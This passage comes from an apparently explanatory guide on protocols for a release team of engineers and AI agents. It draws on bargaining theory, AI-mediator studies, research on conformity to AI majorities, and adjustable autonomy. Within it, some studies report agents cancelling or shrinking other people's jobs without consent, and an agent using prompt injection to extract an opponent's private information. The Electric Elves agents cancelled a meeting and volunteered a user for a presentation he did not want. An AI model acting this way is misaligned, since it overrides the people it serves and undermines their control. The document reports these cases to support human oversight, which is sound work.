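5. Commit. Once five members, including an engineer, have accepted the same version and read every objection to it, the software puts that version to a binding vote under the usual quorum rule.

The team also needs a rule for ending the talks, since the agents that Berdoz and colleagues tested failed mostly by talking until time ran out. Briman and colleagues end the talks as soon as one group contains the required share of members, a simple majority in their simulations. Under that rule, four agents in the release team could end the talks before an engineer had finished typing her objection. A safer rule is to end the talks after three amendments or one hour, whichever comes first. The members then rank the surviving versions, and the team holds the release unless one of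 them beats holding.

### Dividing the gain

Many deals in the bargaining range can be acceptable to both sides, so they need a way to choose one. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. He proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- No other deal is better for one side without being worse for the other.
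- Sides in identical positions get identical shares.
- The units in which a side measures value don't affect the deal.
- Removing options that nobody chose doesn't affect it either.

Suppose an engineer and the testing agent have to divide ten hours on a test server, and each hour is worth one unit to whoever gets it. If they can't agree, the server stays idle. The engineer could still do two units' worth of checks on her laptop, but the agent could do nothing. If she gets x hours, the product of their gains is

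(x − 2)(10 − x).

This is 15 when x is 5 or 7 and 16 when x is 6, so she gets six hours and the agent gets four. In effect, each side first receives its fallback, and then they split the remaining eight units equally.

If a delegate bargains for her and reports her fallback as 0 because she never mentioned the laptop, the product becomes x(10 − x) and the split is five and five. She gets an hour less than she would have with the correct fallback. If her real fallback had been worth six units, the same mistake would have left her worse off than with no deal, which is a reason to let her refuse what her delegate has agreed to.

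The rule also rewards exaggeration. If the delegate reports a fallback of 4, she gets seven hours. The team should check claims about fallbacks where it can, for example by confirming that the tests run on her laptop.

### What impatience costs

Nash's rule doesn't account for how long the talks take. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining in which two sides take turns making offers until one accepts. Each side has a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains if the deal comes one round later. A person may have a lower discount factor than an agent because every extra round interrupts her work.

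Let the agent's factor be a and the person's p. In equilibrium, each side offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. If x is the agent's share when it makes the offer, and y is the person's share when she does, then

1 − x = p × y and 1 − y = a × x.

Solving these gives the agent's share when it moves first:

x = (1 − p) / (1 − ap).

| First offer | Agent's factor | Person's factor | Agent's share | Person's share |
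|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.95 | 0.95 | 51% | 49% |
| Agent | 0.95 | 0.80 | 83% | 17% |
| Person | 0.95 | 0.80 | 79% | 21% |

Letting the impatient person make the last offer helps her far more than letting her go first, which barely helps. Suppose the agent makes one offer, she can make one counter-offer, and both sides get nothing if the agent rejects it. She could claim almost everything in the second round. Because of the delay, that is worth 80% to her in the first round, so the agent has to offer her 80% at once. A limit on the number of rounds can therefore protect a busy person if she makes the final offer.

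These figures assume that both sides know each other's patience and accept any offer that beats waiting. Real bargainers are less calculating. In the trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people made concessions out of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Only a third type of player, a statistical program, pushed hard for gains and often rejected offers. Rubinstein's result is therefore more useful as a warning about protocols with unlimited rounds than as a forecast of which offers an agent will accept.

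### The Habermas Machine

Both theories assume that somebody can express each side's interests as numbers. Members of a group usually have reasons instead, and someone has to turn those into a proposal. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had an AI system do the drafting. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It acts like a mediator who meets each person separately:

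1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predictions using a voting rule that, like Schulze's, near-copies can't distort.
4. The people rank the leading drafts themselves, and each privately criticizes the winner.
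5. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the people rank again.
6. They choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. In one experiment with 75 groups, a randomly chosen member of each group also wrote statements as a human mediator, with some training and a bonus for winning. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after criticism.

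The criticism step is the most useful part for a release team. People preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people simply favoured the later statement, Tessler and colleagues also tested revisions from a version of the machine that was not given the criticisms. People ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher.

The process also brought opinions closer together. In the first of three large samples, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side of an issue rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read one another's opinions didn't converge. However, groups seemed to converge just as much in rounds that the human mediator won, so the convergence may be due more to the procedure than to the AI.

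Dissenters kept some influence. They made up 29% of the average divided group, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In a later trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, groups tended to shift in the same direction on five of nine questions but didn't shift on Brexit.

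*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues partly agree, because people who talk only to a mediator can't read one another's expressions or build relationships. Their system also doesn't check facts, so if everyone wrongly believes that the payments specialist is available, the group statement will contain the same error. A group can also agree on a statement without reaching a decision. All seven members could endorse "we should release carefully", but that is too vague for a server to carry out.

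### From a shared statement to a binding deal

Researchers have since tried AI mediators on binding deals. For *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over a fictional web address. In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought the address by mistake, and a small-business owner wanted it. For some pairs, once they had agreed on a deal, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a replacement. The replacement took effect only if both people accepted it. Otherwise, the first deal stood.

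The timing matters because honesty is riskier before a deal than after one. A buyer with an urgent launch date hides it while they are negotiating the price, since the seller could hold out for more. Once they have a deal, she can safely mention the date because she can fall back on that deal. The seller can then admit that he also wants a quick sale.

Participants adopted the proposed replacement 87% of the time. The new deals rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that the originals lacked. People who had the mediator also rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. Earlier software for improving finished deals did much worse. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement ended up with a better deal. That software made the two sides reopen their negotiation, whereas the AI mediator drafted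 the new terms itself.

Two features of the experiment probably helped produce this result. The instructions told participants that they weren't competing with each other for the bonus, which real buyers and sellers can't assume. The comparison pairs had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from being listened to. The idea still suits the release team. The team could settle on a partial release, have an agent ask each member privately what would improve the plan, and replace the plan only if the same quorum accepts the new version.

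### When a mediator should step in

A mediator that follows a whole discussion has to decide when to speak. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared two mediators on six training cases from Harvard Law School, such as a drug company and a health insurer negotiating a contract. Language models played all the parties. One mediator had only basic conversational skills. The other looked for clashing perceptions, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication, and spoke when a problem seemed urgent enough.

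The table shows how much agreement rose during the talks, in percentage points, with each figure averaged over 30 conversations.

| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Basic mediator | Mediator that looks for trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to accommodate | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

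The second mediator helped when the parties were competing but did harm when they were avoiding conflict. Parties avoiding conflict settled the easy topics first, and a mediator that was quick to intervene may have interrupted their progress. Because the parties were simulated and another model scored their agreement, the pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

A mediator should probably wait for signs of deadlock, such as the same objection coming up twice without an amendment. The team also shouldn't judge a mediator by whether agreement rises immediately. Liu and colleagues found no correlation between a model's rating of an intervention's quality and the change in agreement straight afterwards. One reason is that good mediators sometimes bring hidden disagreements into the open.

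### Advisors, coaches and delegates

AI can also help one side of a negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this with 243 people in groups of three. The players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. Each group played three games of nine turns, with a different kind of help in each, and players could always ignore it. All three kinds used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

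| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Suggests a move that the player can edit | Comments on a move that the player has drafted | Makes the move, with no chance to stop it |
| Players who preferred it | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Group's gain compared with groups without AI, in points out of a possible 100 | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Joint gain per trade proposed with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
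| Joint gain per trade proposed without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

Players liked the advisor best, but groups gained most with the delegate. The evidence for the second finding is weak, because its p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 when corrected for three comparisons, and the groups without AI came from an earlier study.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the proposals they requested from the advisor, more often making the trade smaller than larger. With the coach, they kept 96% of their decisions to accept or decline an offer. The table only partly supports this explanation, because trades proposed with AI were about as good with the advisor as with the delegate. The larger difference was in trades that people proposed on their own. Good offers from delegates may have raised everyone's standards, or the people who chose to play without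 a delegate may have been better traders.

The game also favoured delegation. Each turn lasted 60 seconds, and the AI used more than ten of them, which left players little time to think about its advice. The chips had fixed values, so players had no knowledge of context to add when they edited a proposal. This suggests that the release team could use delegates to divide things like server hours, and use advisors for the release itself, where an engineer's change may be the most valuable part of a proposal.

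Players in this game couldn't see who was using AI. If players can see this, an AI delegate may get worse offers. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played in groups of three, where any two players could agree on how to split 12 points. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

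The gap was similar whether the instructions described the AI as independent (£0.160 a round) or as acting for a person (£0.148). It persisted even in deals that all three players accepted, so unanimous acceptance doesn't prove that the terms are fair. An engineer could therefore lose out merely because an AI delegate speaks for her. The team's software can reduce this risk by hiding who made each proposal.

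### One agent each, or one for everyone

When each person has their own agent, the agents also have to coordinate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single coordinator that serves everyone with teams in which each person has an agent. In its 77 scenarios, people's requests compete for something limited, such as a budget or a clinic's calendar.

In the case closest to the release team, four people each wanted a fix included in a release, but there was too little time to test all the fixes. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 92% of the best possible value, while the separate agents achieved 81% even though they could message one another. When agents shared a computing budget, the coordinator achieved 64% and the separate agents achieved 30%.

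Larger teams left more of the work undone. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without their consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

Agents also committed too early. In one set of scenarios, a person made a special request about a group order or booking, such as wanting only a side dish. In at least 94% of runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request had reached that agent's working context in only 47% to 67% of runs. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 46% of unchanged reruns and in 73% of reruns where the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. This supports making members read every objection before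 they commit.

Separate agents can do better than a coordinator. In the release scenario, a team with a lead, a stated order of priority and an instruction to drop the last fix reached 97% of the best value, more than the coordinator did. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

These remedies work by telling the agents what matters most, but mixed teams often disagree about that. A coordinator that isn't given a ranking of priorities has to choose one itself, and then nobody in the negotiation represents the person whose request it ranks last. The engineers would do better to agree on priorities first and then let separate agents bargain within them.

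### Whether stronger models win better terms

Agents have already bargained over real goods on people's behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each agent interviewed its user for less than ten minutes, received a budget of $100 and then bargained without checking back. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for the same model of snowboard that the buyer already owned. The employees later exchanged the goods.

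All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The company also ran parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. When Opus sold an item in one of these markets and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. The median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents.

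People hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two markets, 11 preferred Haiku's result. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which agents traded books, the model again mattered more than the instructions, though tough instructions brought a slight advantage this time, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some cooperative agents accepted books that their users wanted less so that everyone would get one. This may be good for the group, but users might want a say in it. The market's main weakness was that agents had too little information about their users' preferences. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the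 same order as its user 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These were volunteers at one company trading cheap goods, but simulations suggest the same. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports significant financial losses for users whose agents face stronger ones in consumer markets. Agents can also cheat. According to 凤凰网, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, and in one of them an agent used prompt injection (slipping instructions into a message) to try to make its opponent reveal private information.

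The release team should therefore run all its delegates on equally strong models. It can also keep an engineer's fallback value out of her delegate's messages and memory, and have ordinary code reject any deal below it. The delegate then can't leak the number, but it also can't use it to argue for better terms. People rarely notice when a weak negotiator has represented them, so the team should occasionally replay old negotiations with the delegates' models swapped and compare the deals.

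## Keeping human votes independent of the AI majority

Requiring an engineer's vote protects the release team only if her vote adds information that the agents' votes lack. If she approves a release because she sees that all five agents recommend it, her vote only counts their judgment a second time.

Suppose all five agents wrongly favour a release in one decision out of ten, and an engineer who judges for herself catches 80% of those mistakes. The agents and the engineer then approve a bad release together in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of decisions. If she simply adopts the agents' view in a fraction c of cases, the figure becomes

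0.1 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.2].

This is 6% when c is 0.5 and 10% when c is 1, the same as if she had no vote.

Her approval also becomes weaker evidence. Suppose she would approve 90% of good updates and 20% of bad ones on her own. Her approval then multiplies the odds that an update is good by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If she follows the agents half the time when they recommend a release, she approves 95% of the good updates and 60% of the bad ones, and the multiplier falls to 1.6.

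A human voter can reasonably copy the agents if they are right more often than she is, because this makes her own vote more accurate. But the team already has the agents' votes, and it needs her to notice what they missed.

### Why people go along with a group

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people adopt the group's answer because they think the others are more likely to be right, from normative conformity, in which they adopt it to be accepted or to avoid disapproval for disagreeing. An engineer might approve a release because the agents have read more of the code, or because she doesn't want to be the one who holds everybody up. Anonymous voting would help only with the second motive, but hiding the agents' votes until she has voted deals with both.

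In the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, participants did a visual task with an obvious answer. When everyone else gave the same wrong answer, the participants went along with it in 37% of trials on average. Later experiments have replaced the other people with AI.

### Panels of one, three and five advisors

In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions with the help of AI advisors. Each person judged 50 cases of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see their partner again. People first answered alone, then read each advisor's prediction and explanation and gave a final answer. The advisors were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. People were right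 about 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

Three advisors helped more than one did on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task. If the advisors' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78.4% of the time with three advisors and 83.7% with five. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement with five advisors partly to confusion when the panel was nearly evenly split. Shared errors may also have contributed, because all the advisors had learned from the same data.

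Agreement among the advisors mattered more than their number. The table covers panels of three, in cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to a correct majority, advisors unanimous | Switched to a correct majority, one dissenter | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, advisors unanimous | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, one dissenter |
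|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When all three advisors were wrong, people abandoned a correct answer 58% to 79% of the time. When one advisor dissented, they usually kept it. But they also became less willing to accept good advice, so dissent made them more cautious without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

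In panels of five, a single dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task, with no reliable effect on the income task. When the panel split three to two, the advice didn't improve accuracy on any task. These comparisons are weaker evidence than those between panel sizes, because Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign dissent at random. It arose in cases where the advisors' models differed, and people may have treated those cases differently anyway.

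People probably conformed mostly because they thought the majority was right. On average, every group rated the pressure from the advisors at 1.6 or less on a scale from 0 to 6. One participant explained that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", though another felt they "had to go along". Giving the advisors faces, names and a conversational tone did not change average accuracy or reliance. Telling an engineer to stand up to the agents may therefore do little, because she may be following them out of trust rather than pressure.

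### Majorities and dissenters in a group chat

Agents in a chat can also repeat themselves, answer objections and change sides. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, put 127 people into chats with three GPT-4o agents. Each person discussed one factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and one question of values, such as whether customers must always tip. They gave their opinion and their confidence before the chat and after each of four rounds. Lee and Lee assigned people at random to one of three conditions:

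- In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the person throughout.
- In the minority condition, one agent opposed the person and two supported them.
- In the shifting condition, the chat began with one opponent, and the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

Opinions on factual claims moved furthest in the majority condition. By the last round, they had moved an average of 0.75 standard deviations more than in the minority condition and 1.04 more than in the shifting condition. The conditions didn't differ on questions of values.

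However, larger changes of opinion weren't always towards the agents, and their direction didn't differ reliably between conditions. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) classifies how each person's opinion developed. Of the 41 people who faced a unanimous majority on a factual claim, 10 moved towards the agents, 7 hardened their original view and 24 went back and forth. Some people took repetitive messages as a sign of coordinated pressure and resisted, but a vote cast against the agents out of annoyance isn't independent of them either.

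People's confidence rose faster under a unanimous majority than with a single opponent. In the shifting condition it rose later, and by the end it was 0.77 standard deviations higher than in the minority condition. Lee and Lee suggest that people saw the growing agreement as accumulating evidence, even when there was no new information. In the release team, an agent that changes its vote should therefore have to state the new fact that persuaded it.

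The minority condition doesn't show how much an ally helps someone who is outnumbered. People in that condition had two of the three agents on their side, so they had less reason to change their position.

### Experts who see two AIs agree

People with expert knowledge seem to resist a wrong AI majority much better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players, who competed in teams with two AI teammates each. On bonus questions, the players agreed on an answer among themselves, then saw both AIs' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, before settling on a final answer.

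The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AIs' answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. When both AIs offered the same correct answer, teams switched 82% of the time, compared with 45% when the AIs disagreed.

Teams that started with a correct answer gave it up in 12.9% of the 62 cases where neither AI supported it, but in only 0.5% of the 604 cases where at least one did. Gor and colleagues report conflicting results for the narrower case where both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. They write that teams wrongly gave in over 10% of the time, but their results table lists no such errors when the AIs agreed.

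An AI that agrees with a team can also do harm when the team is wrong. In 31 cases, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and teams missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. When neither AI backed the team's wrong answer, teams missed a correct suggestion only 2.0% of the time.

The experts' 12.9% is far below the 58% to 79% in Tsuchiya and Baba's unanimous panels. Knowing the subject and being able to discuss the answer with other people probably helped. But the difference may come partly from the task, because a correct quiz answer is easier to recognize than a correct forecast about a stranger.

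### How the agents' share changes a group

All of these experiments measured how people respond to AI advice. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested what happens when agents are ordinary members of the group and everyone can influence everyone else. Each group had 24 members, who played a description game for 40 rounds:

1. The software paired the members at random. They knew that a partner might be an AI, but not which partners were.
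2. Both partners saw the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces, and each described it in one sentence.
3. Each then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more money for higher scores.
4. The software formed new pairs for the next round.

Consensus strength is the average similarity between all the members' sentences in the final round, adjusted for individual style.

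| Agents' share | People | Agents | Consensus strength | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

A few agents helped people agree, but larger numbers made agreement harder. Agreement recovered when agents made up three-quarters of the group, but the group then described figures the way the agents did. The group with three agents settled on descriptions such as a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 agents listed triangles and squares. The average score for how far a description compares the figure to something real fell from 0.80 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. When agents dominated the group, people also agreed less with the final description, even though the sentences they wrote matched it.

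### Why the agents prevailed

Chen and colleagues identify two causes. All the agents ran on the same model, so their sentences were much more alike than the people's before anyone had interacted. People also adopted more of their partners' wording than agents did in the first 20 rounds.

A simple averaging model shows how these causes combine. Suppose people move a fraction h of the way towards each partner's position, agents move a fraction a, and agents hold a share s of the seats. In a large group with random pairs, everyone ends up between the people's average starting point and the agents'. The agents' weight in the result is

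hs / [hs + a(1 − s)].

If people move twice as far as agents, agents with a third of the seats have half the influence. With five of the seven seats, as in the release team, they have 83%. Because the agents start close together, they all move the group toward roughly the same position. The model predicts that every group will eventually agree, so it can't explain the weak consensus in groups with a middling share of agents. Chen and colleagues think that neither side in those groups adapted fully to the other.

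The researchers tested the second cause by changing the agents' instructions in groups that were one-third agents. They also measured the ratio of the agents' influence on the group's ideas to their influence on its vocabulary, which was 0.60 under neutral instructions. Telling agents to imitate their partners lowered the ratio to 0.34 and didn't significantly change consensus strength. Telling them to stick to their own wording raised it to 1.30, meaning they influenced ideas more than vocabulary, but weakened the consensus by 9.6%.

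Replacing the model with a smaller one from the same family raised consensus strength from 0.534 to 0.725 and lowered the ratio to 0.46. The smaller model's descriptions were inconsistent from round to round, so it influenced people less and they converged more with one another. A company that upgrades its agents may therefore increase their influence on the engineers without adding any. But the comparison covers only two sizes of one model, so it is only a reason to check for this effect after an upgrade.

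### How far the result carries over

The game was artificial in that it had no right answer and paid people to match their partners. They lost nothing by giving way, unlike an engineer who gives way on a bad release. The participants were also recruited from Chinese universities and wrote in English, which may have made the agents' wording more attractive to them.

The study is also too small and narrow to show that one-eighth is a safe limit. The participant counts are consistent with one group of 24 per condition, so the dip at one-third could partly reflect how one group happened to develop. One condition had only three agents and another only six people. Chen and colleagues tested only Qwen models, and they warn that the shares at which behaviour changes may differ for other models.

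People can move away from the AI majority's choice when copying it leaves them worse off. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, people and agents chose repeatedly between two roads, each slower the more players used it. The 24 groups each had 20 players, of whom 5, 10 or 15 were agents. Traffic became more uneven as the agents' share grew, but people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips averaged 80. People had a reason to differ from the agents, and each trip gave them quick feedback. A release vote offers less of both, because the problems with a bad release may take weeks to appear.

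People can also influence agents. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), agents in mixed groups performed better than agents in AI-only groups, while people did about as well as in human-only groups. People in the mixed groups also used a wider range of words. Having many AI agents in a group therefore doesn't always make people more alike, so a team has to measure the effect on its own decisions.

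### Recording human votes first

The release team's software should record each engineer's vote before it shows her the agents' votes or the other engineer's. Tsuchiya and Baba, Lee and Lee, and Gor and colleagues all had people answer first, but none of them tested whether this helps by comparing it with showing the AI's answers from the start. Answering first clearly doesn't prevent conformity later, since many of their participants went on to abandon correct answers. It does provide a record of what each person thought beforehand.

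An engineer who votes before seeing the agents' votes still needs evidence. The software can show her the test results and error logs while holding back the agents' recommendations. Once it has stored her first vote as a draft, it can reveal the agents' votes and reasons and let her revise. Revisions should be allowed because the quiz teams gained so much from them.

Her revised vote should count towards the five votes a release needs. The team also requires one of those votes to come from an engineer. For a release that is hard to undo, the team could let an engineer's approval meet that requirement only if she also approved in her first vote or cites a fact she has learned since. "All five agents agree" wouldn't count as such a fact. Nobody has tested this condition, and it would make some releases wait for the other engineer even when the first had good reason to change her mind.

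### Showing dissent

If one agent votes to hold, the engineers should see its vote and reason beside the majority's. Researchers have partly tested this. Tsuchiya and Baba found less overreliance when an advisor dissented, but they hadn't chosen those cases at random. Lee and Lee assigned their conditions at random, but their dissenting agent disagreed with the person, not the majority.

The dissent has to be real, because an agent that the team instructs to object every time will often be wrong, and people may learn to ignore it. Real dissent is more likely if the agents also vote before reading one another's answers. When the agents split three to two, knowing which facts the two sides disagree on helps the engineers more than knowing the count. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest presenting the advisors' reasons so that people can compare them easily, but they didn't test this.

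### Showing which agents share a model

Five AI votes look like five independent opinions, even when correlated errors mean they provide about as much evidence as two. The screen could therefore read "five votes for release, all from one model". Lee and Lee propose showing whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and marking where several agents reuse the same evidence. They also suggest waiting to show agreement when opinions converge quickly. They haven't tested these proposals.

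Some indirect evidence supports labeling AI agents. In the chats, people looked for signs of whether the agents were acting independently or as a coalition. In the description game, people were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it. This resistance disappeared in the group with 18 agents, so labels may help least in groups with the most agents.

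People make worse offers to bargaining partners they believe to be AI, so labels identifying AI participants should appear only after any negotiation has ended and the engineers have recorded their own votes.

### Limiting the agents' share

This step has the best experimental support, because two studies, by Chen and colleagues and by Ezaki and colleagues, varied the share of agents directly. But one studied wording and the other studied traffic, and neither included a binding vote. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, larger panels didn't consistently make people rely more on AI, so the danger may come less from the number of agents than from how often they all agree.

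Agents make up 71% of the release team. Removing some would mean losing useful checks, and replacing them with different models might not add much variety, since *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that adding AI doesn't necessarily make a group more diverse. A simpler option is to limit how many agents the engineers hear from. All five could check the update and vote, while one presents the findings, including any dissent. This reduces the agents' share of the conversation without changing the quorum. But it gives one agent control over the summary, so the engineers should be able to open the original reports. No experiment has compared this arrangement with letting every agent speak.

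### Signs that independence has been lost

A high rate of agreement between engineers and agents proves little. If an engineer and the agents' majority are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will still agree on 82% of two-way decisions. Easy decisions push the figure higher. With first and final votes on record, the team can look for more specific signs:

- Engineers often switch to the agents' side after seeing the votes, and they rarely cite a new fact.
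- They switch much more often when the agents are unanimous than when one dissents, even on updates of similar difficulty.
- Their confidence rises after they see that the agents agree, although the evidence hasn't changed.
- Their first votes increasingly match the agents', and their reasons repeat the agents' phrases. In the description game, agents influenced the group's words before they influenced its ideas.
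- Engineers and agents make the same mistakes more often than their separate error rates would predict.
- Engineers vote for decisions that they later say they disagreed with.

The most direct measure of independence is how often an engineer keeps a correct first vote after seeing that most of the agents voted for a wrong answer. If the agents' majority is wrong in 3% of decisions, a hundred decisions will include only about three such errors, and the engineer's first vote won't be right in all of them. As with planted errors, the team can collect more cases by replaying old decisions with a false majority, if the engineers have agreed to such tests. An engineer who keeps 18 of 20 correct votes in these replays still adds protection against the agents' errors. If she keeps only four, approval fatigue could be part of the reason, so the team should repeat the test when she is rested before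 concluding that the agents swayed her.

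## Waiting for a slow human

An engineer may judge a release better than the agents do but answer too late to help, so the protocol has to specify how long the agents wait for her and what happens if she doesn't answer.

### How the Electric Elves waited

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000, when they let a team of agents called the Electric Elves organize parts of their working day. Each researcher had an agent named Friday. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how Friday could postpone meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. It asked its user for instructions on their computer or a handheld device.

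One of Friday's tasks was to tell colleagues whether its user would be at a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, so Friday learned from past cases when to leave the decision to the user. It then waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues wasted time waiting in the meeting room because the user didn't reply and Friday told them nothing.

The researchers then let Friday decide by itself if the user hadn't answered within five minutes. This worked better on the whole, but once the agents ran around the clock, they made some serious mistakes. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

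Waiting indefinitely didn't account for the problems the delay caused everyone else, and the five-minute limit didn't account for how much worse Friday's decisions could be than its user's. Before cancelling the weekly meeting, Friday could have postponed it once, for long enough to get an answer.

### Planning the handovers in advance

A transfer of control hands a decision from an agent to a person, or back. Scerri and colleagues define a transfer-of-control strategy as a planned sequence of such handovers and of changes to the team's schedule. The agent works through the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision. A few letters are enough to write a strategy down:

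- A means that the agent decides.
- H means that the human has control for as long as it takes.
- H(5) gives the human control for at most five minutes, so H(5)A means that the agent decides after five minutes without an answer.
- D changes the schedule to buy time, for instance by postponing a meeting.

The Elves had gone from H, in which the agent waits for its user to decide, to H(5)A, in which the agent decides after five minutes without an answer. Under H(5)DH(10)A, Friday would ask its user, postpone the meeting after five minutes without an answer, wait up to ten more minutes, and then decide if the user still hadn't answered.

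### What a strategy is worth

Four things determine a strategy's expected utility, which is its average value over everything that might happen:

- Decision quality, Q, is the expected value of a decision, including the chance of a mistake and what the mistake would cost. It differs between the human (Q_H) and the agent (Q_A).
- Response probability, P(t), describes how likely an answer is at each moment t.
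- Wait cost, W(t), is what the team loses by leaving the decision unmade until t.
- The cost of changing the schedule, Dcost, is the price of buying an amount of time called Dvalue.

A decision made at time t is worth its quality minus the wait cost. Averaging over all the times at which it might come gives

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt.

If the human has control until a limit T and the agent then decides, this becomes

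EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A − W(T)],

where S(T) is the chance that she hasn't answered by T.

A schedule change alters the wait cost. Suppose the agent postpones a meeting at time Δ. By then the team has lost W(Δ), and postponing doesn't bring that back. From then on, the cost grows as if the time were t − Dvalue instead of t, so the further loss between Δ and t is W(t − Dvalue) − W(Δ − Dvalue). The total cost of a decision at t is therefore

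W(Δ) + W(t − Dvalue) − W(Δ − Dvalue) + Dcost.

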